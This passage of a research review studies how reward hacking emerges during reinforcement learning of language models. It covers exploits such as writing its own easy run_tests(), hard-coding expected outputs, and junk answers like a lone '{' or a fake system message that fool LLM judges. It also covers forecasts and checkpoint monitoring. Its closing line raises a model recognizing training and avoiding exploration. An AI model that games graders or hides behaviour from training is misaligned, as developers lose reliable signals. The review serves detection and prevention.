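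Most of the studies below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each rollout with the others on the same prompt and divides by the spread of their rewards. If one rollout in a group of 16 wins, its advantage is about 3.9 standard deviations. This advantage is large, but it is the same whether the win had probability 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹, whereas a natural gradient would in effect give the rarer win a million times more weight. For very rare strategies, GRPO should therefore behave more like the plain gradient. If each win raises the log-odds by a roughly fixed amount *c*, the strategy's probability rises sharply once the run has sampled enough rollouts to expect about 1/*c* wins at the starting probability *p*, whatever *p* is. The forecast then depends on whether the run is long enough to reach that point.

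### Prime Intellect's planted words

Prime Intellect also used planted words to measure how a word's starting frequency affects how quickly its use takes off. It had the same small Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a different word in each run. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
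|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that baseline frequency predicts how fast a hack emerges, that rare hacks emerge slowly but are still possible, and that no degree of rarity is safe. The order in which the words emerged supports the first claim. The times fall between the two rules in the illustration. "Copper" was 25 times rarer than "forgotten" and took about 4 times as long, compared with the roughly 25 times expected under a plain gradient and 2.3 times under a natural gradient.

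The frequencies of the rarest words are very uncertain. All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the baseline came from 640 stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in one of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for one occurrence in 640 stories is 0.004% to 0.9%, so the data do not show that "Tuesday" was rarer than "ocean".

The experiment also does not test outputs rare enough for importance sampling to be useful. At a fixed rate of 0.16%, the 12,800 rollouts of a run would contain about 20 hits. A word with probability 10⁻⁶ would have had about a 1% chance of appearing at all. The claim that no rarity is safe is therefore an extrapolation from words common enough to count in ordinary samples.

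### The LeetCode loophole

Deng and colleagues' main environment has a more realistic exploit. It uses 992 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The prompt says that a function, run_tests(), will check the solution, but the grader accepts the model's own version of that function. The model can therefore earn full reward by writing easy tests, and the prompt doesn't mention this.

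In an earlier open experiment with the same loophole, Qwen3-4B used it, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers before training. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about one attempt every four steps. In every run without countermeasures, exploits outnumbered correct answers after some 80 to 100 steps. The starting rate alone would have produced about 20 attempts by then. This fits the idea that rarity only delays an exploit, but a test of 10,000 rollouts before training would again have revealed it, with about nine hits. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, a run of 200 steps would have had a 5% chance of at least one attempt.

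Deng and colleagues built a second loophole, in which a program earns full reward if it passes the few example tests printed in the prompt. Before training, among the answers that passed only those examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common and programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer. Hard-coding nevertheless came to dominate, plausibly because it passes the examples every time, whereas a wrong program passes only by luck.

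The training setup also affects when an exploit takes over. Deng and colleagues found that, from the same starting policy, using more rollouts per prompt could make the takeover happen earlier. Training on the easiest problems first also made it happen earlier than many other orderings did. They suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hardest problems for the end, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

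### How many wins it takes

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, looked for what determines whether training picks up a rare action. They trained small language models from scratch on puzzles where the best action was known exactly. When that action was rare at the start, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups containing a win predicted which would happen, and at about 35 the two outcomes were equally likely. Changing the learning rate, optimizer or model size (from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters) moved this threshold, but the expected number still predicted the outcome.

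For a rare strategy, the number of groups with a win is close to *Np*. If the threshold of 35 carried over to a run of 50 million rollouts, a strategy with a starting probability of 7 × 10⁻⁷ would have even odds of being found. Nobody has shown that the threshold carries over to large models. The experiments also tested correct actions rather than exploits, though the gradient does not depend on that difference.

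In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found a similar pattern with real flaws in a grader. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. They collected 14 families of worthless answers that such judges sometimes accept, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model belonged to any of these families, and three control runs of 300 steps never learned one.

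To study what happens at higher starting rates, they put examples of the 14 patterns into the data for a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They then defined a pattern's exposure as

256 × (starting probability) × (share of problems on which the judge accepts it),

which is the expected number of rewarded hits in the first step. The step at which a pattern took off was roughly 280 divided by its exposure. The fitted exponent was −1.03, close to the −1 of the plain-gradient rule. By the time they took off, the winning patterns had each collected between 234 and 804 rewards.

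### Whether rarity prevents an exploit or delays it

In several results, rarity seems to have hindered training. These include Lyu and colleagues' control runs and EleutherAI's largely unsuccessful attempts to elicit exploits from Qwen 3 models by reinforcement learning. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's scores for one surface feature, such as self-praise or a particular format. Exploitation emerged in six of their eight settings, and they suggest that in the other two the feature was too rare to find in the time available.

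None of these runs was long enough to show whether learning was prevented or only delayed. If Lyu and colleagues' timing formula held far outside the range where they fitted it, the unmodified policy would take at least 10,000 steps to learn one of the patterns, even from a judge that accepted all of them, but their runs stopped at 300. At a rate of 19 in 174,760, one of their runs would contain about 8 such responses, and a run of 50 million rollouts would contain about 5,400. A rate low enough to protect a small experiment would therefore give little protection in a run of that size.

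Delay alone doesn't predict which strategies a run will find. A strategy must also earn more than the average reward to spread, and one that earns less becomes rarer however long the run is. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a judge accepted a fake system message ("all verification checks must return...") on 30% of problems and the starting policy's ordinary outputs 26% of the time. The fake message's average reward was therefore barely higher than an ordinary answer's, and its use stayed flat even in a run where it ranked first by exposure.

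The difficulty of the honest task therefore matters as much as the starting rate. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, exploitation spread only on hard problems. On easy ones, the judge already accepted 61% to 67% of answers, so an accepted exploit had little advantage, and patterns failed to spread even at nearly five times the lowest exposure that had succeeded on hard problems. In Prime Intellect's runs, the hidden word took over after 77 steps when the honest score could improve gradually, but after only 47 when that score was perfect from the start and 38 when it was almost unreachable. The results are compatible because Prime Intellect added its hidden reward to the honest one, so a model with a perfect honest score could still gain by using the word. In Lyu and colleagues' setting, a correct answer already earned as much as an exploit could.

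### Forecasts made before the run

Lyu and colleagues then recorded forecasts before training and checked them afterwards. In six runs they raised the starting rates of only two patterns. They chose each pair so that exposure favoured one pattern while either the starting probability or the judge's acceptance rate alone favoured the other. The first column shows the pattern favoured by exposure, with its starting probability and the share of problems on which the judge accepted it in brackets.

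| Predicted winner | Rival | Forecast step (90% range) | Actual step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of expert analysis (2.1%, 61%) | Unproved claim to be correct (0.59%, 90%) | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| The same, second run (2.2%, 61%) | The same (0.39%, 90%) | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| "{" (2.5%, 69%) | "Thought process:" (0.66%, 86%) | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| The same, second run (2.6%, 69%) | The same (0.56%, 86%) | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
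| Unproved claim to be correct (1.4%, 90%) | Fake system message (1.9%, 30%) | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| The same, second run (1.6%, 90%) | The same (2.0%, 30%) | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

The predicted pattern took off first in all six runs, always within the stated range but earlier than its centre. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule and forecast which pattern would take its place. They were right in three and wrong in the run with the fake system message.

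These are the clearest successes so far, and they needed no rare-event estimation. Lyu and colleagues measured starting probabilities with 4,000 or more ordinary samples per policy, which was enough because every pattern that took off first in a run started at 0.75% or higher, or at least about 30 hits in 4,000 samples. They also studied one small model and 14 patterns known in advance, at starting rates they had raised themselves.

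Deng and colleagues forecast the timing of a takeover with a simulator, SimHack. For each training problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, an exploit and anything else. At each step, it draws rollouts from these probabilities, then shifts the probabilities according to which rollouts did better than the others on the same problem. A reward on one problem can also shift the probabilities on the rest. They estimated the size of these effects from ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used SimHack to predict when exploits would reach half of all rollouts for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes.

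SimHack's predicted median step was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, probably because its runs never reached the halfway mark and all got the same maximum value. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to pick four orderings of the training problems and then ran them. On average, exploits became dominant 96.6% later than under four standard orderings. The simulator was forecasting new runs, but for a known exploit that the reference runs had already learned. Deng and colleagues sampled each problem 1,024 times before training, but some problems could still show no exploit. For those problems, the simulator substitutes a small positive probability, which a rare-output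 estimate could replace.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast close to the natural-gradient version of the two-strategy model. It uses the replicator equation from population genetics, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. The developers used a few dozen scored groups of responses to measure how common each behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favoured it. They fitted one learning constant on a single completed run, and with that constant the equation predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. They then used the equation to design rewards that suppressed unnecessary formatting. A few dozen groups would not reveal a behaviour with a starting probability of 10⁻⁶, so the method was shown to work only for behaviours that were already visible.

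Results outside language models are mixed. *CriticHack* (2026) forecasts how robot policies will change under a visual reward model by giving more weight to the initial policy's higher-reward rollouts. The forecasts for a stacking task were correct in all three layouts tested. In a wider comparison of 26 settings, the researchers set the strength of this weighting from the reward gain each run had reached, which is not known before the run.

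*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) registered predictions of how many out of ten small agents would farm a reward instead of solving the task, and it reports the failed predictions as well as the successful ones. In one round, two of the six predictions were right, and both had wide ranges (2 to 8 agents, and 6 to 10). One failed prediction was that at most two agents would farm the reward, but seven did. Another was that between two and eight would, but none did.

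### Estimating again at checkpoints

A forecast made from the starting policy can be right about the first exploit but wrong about the one that remains at the end. In three of the first four runs in the table of paired patterns, the rival overtook the predicted winner 10, 20 and 130 steps after the winner took off. These rivals had starting exposures of 0.89 to 1.46, below the lowest value (1.92) at which any pattern in the main runs had taken off. Once the first pattern filled most of each group, the judge's acceptance rate for that pattern became the average that other patterns had to exceed, and the rivals had higher acceptance rates. In the remaining run, the rival also had a higher acceptance rate, but the policy had stopped producing it by then.

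Training also changes the probabilities of strategies that it doesn't reward. When Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday", the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share containing "seven" by 12, apparently because the model moved to a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no shifts like these. Reinforcing one strategy can therefore make the starting probability of another out of date.

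Counting how often a strategy appears in rollouts sampled at checkpoints may give very little warning before it takes over. Under the plain-gradient rule with *D* = 1, a strategy that starts at a probability of 10⁻⁶ needs about a million units of time to take over. Its probability reaches only 10⁻⁵ after 90% of that time and 10⁻⁴ after 99%, so a check of 10,000 rollouts would probably find nothing until the last 1%. Under the natural-gradient rule, the strategy would pass 10⁻⁴ a third of the way to takeover, which leaves the other two thirds as warning. Rare-output estimates at checkpoints would be most useful under the plain-gradient rule, where you can learn little from repeated counts of zero about how close the strategy is to taking over.

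The reward curve doesn't show which strategies a run has found. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that average reward depends on the total share of accepted answers, not on how many of them are exploits. If correct answers fall from 40% to 35% while exploits rise from 5% to 30%, the reward rises from 45% to 65%, and the run appears to be going well.

Beigi and colleagues' score, which measures how well the model understands the flaw in its grader, could help developers decide how often to check a run. Frequent hacking began within about 20 steps when the score was near 0.55, within about 40 when it was near 0.35, and after more than 60 when it was 0.15. A developer who checked every 50 steps could see a low score at one checkpoint and frequent hacking two checkpoints later.

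### Strategies that nobody listed

Step 1 limits all the others. EleutherAI warns that researchers can estimate the probability of one class of exploits precisely and still miss a more probable class. Lyu and colleagues likewise say a larger model may find patterns outside their 14 families.

The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much a list of exploit types leaves out. It puts the chance that the next sample shows an unseen type at about the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. At EleutherAI's first checkpoint, about 10,000 rollouts contained two exploits of different types, so the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, as large as the combined rate of the exploits already seen. An estimate based on two observations is very imprecise, but other types did appear later, four of them only from checkpoint 25 onwards. The method also requires recognizing unfamiliar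 exploits, which EleutherAI could do with a second, sound grader. A developer with only the flawed grader would mistake an unlisted exploit for a correct answer.

A run can contain many exploits even when each one is very unlikely. If a thousand unlisted exploits each have a probability of 10⁻⁸ per rollout, any particular one has a 39% chance of appearing in 50 million rollouts, but the run would contain about 500 instances in all. Estimates made one strategy at a time also do not measure whether a reward for one exploit makes the others more likely.

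Hits can also be concentrated in a few environments. Suppose an exploit has an average probability of 10⁻⁶ across 10,000 environments, each of which gets 5,000 rollouts. If the exploit is equally likely everywhere, its 50 expected hits will fall in about 50 different environments. If it works in only one environment, it has a probability of 1% there, and all 50 hits reinforce the same behaviour on the same prompt. An evaluator who tested 100 environments chosen at random would miss that environment 99 times in 100. The exploit could still affect the whole run, because the effects of rewards on one problem can spread to others. In one environment, the most influential problem by SimHack's measure of that spread was one where the model had hard-coded the answers for three inputs and returned 0 for everything else.

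Jones and colleagues fitted the tail of the elicitation probabilities for user prompts. Doing the same for a sample of training environments might predict how bad the worst environment is, but no published study seems to have tested this. The method would also need a measurable probability in each sampled environment, where direct sampling may give only zeros.

These forecasts all assume that a model tries a strategy as often in training as it did in the earlier test. This would be false for a model that recognized it was being trained and avoided exploring.
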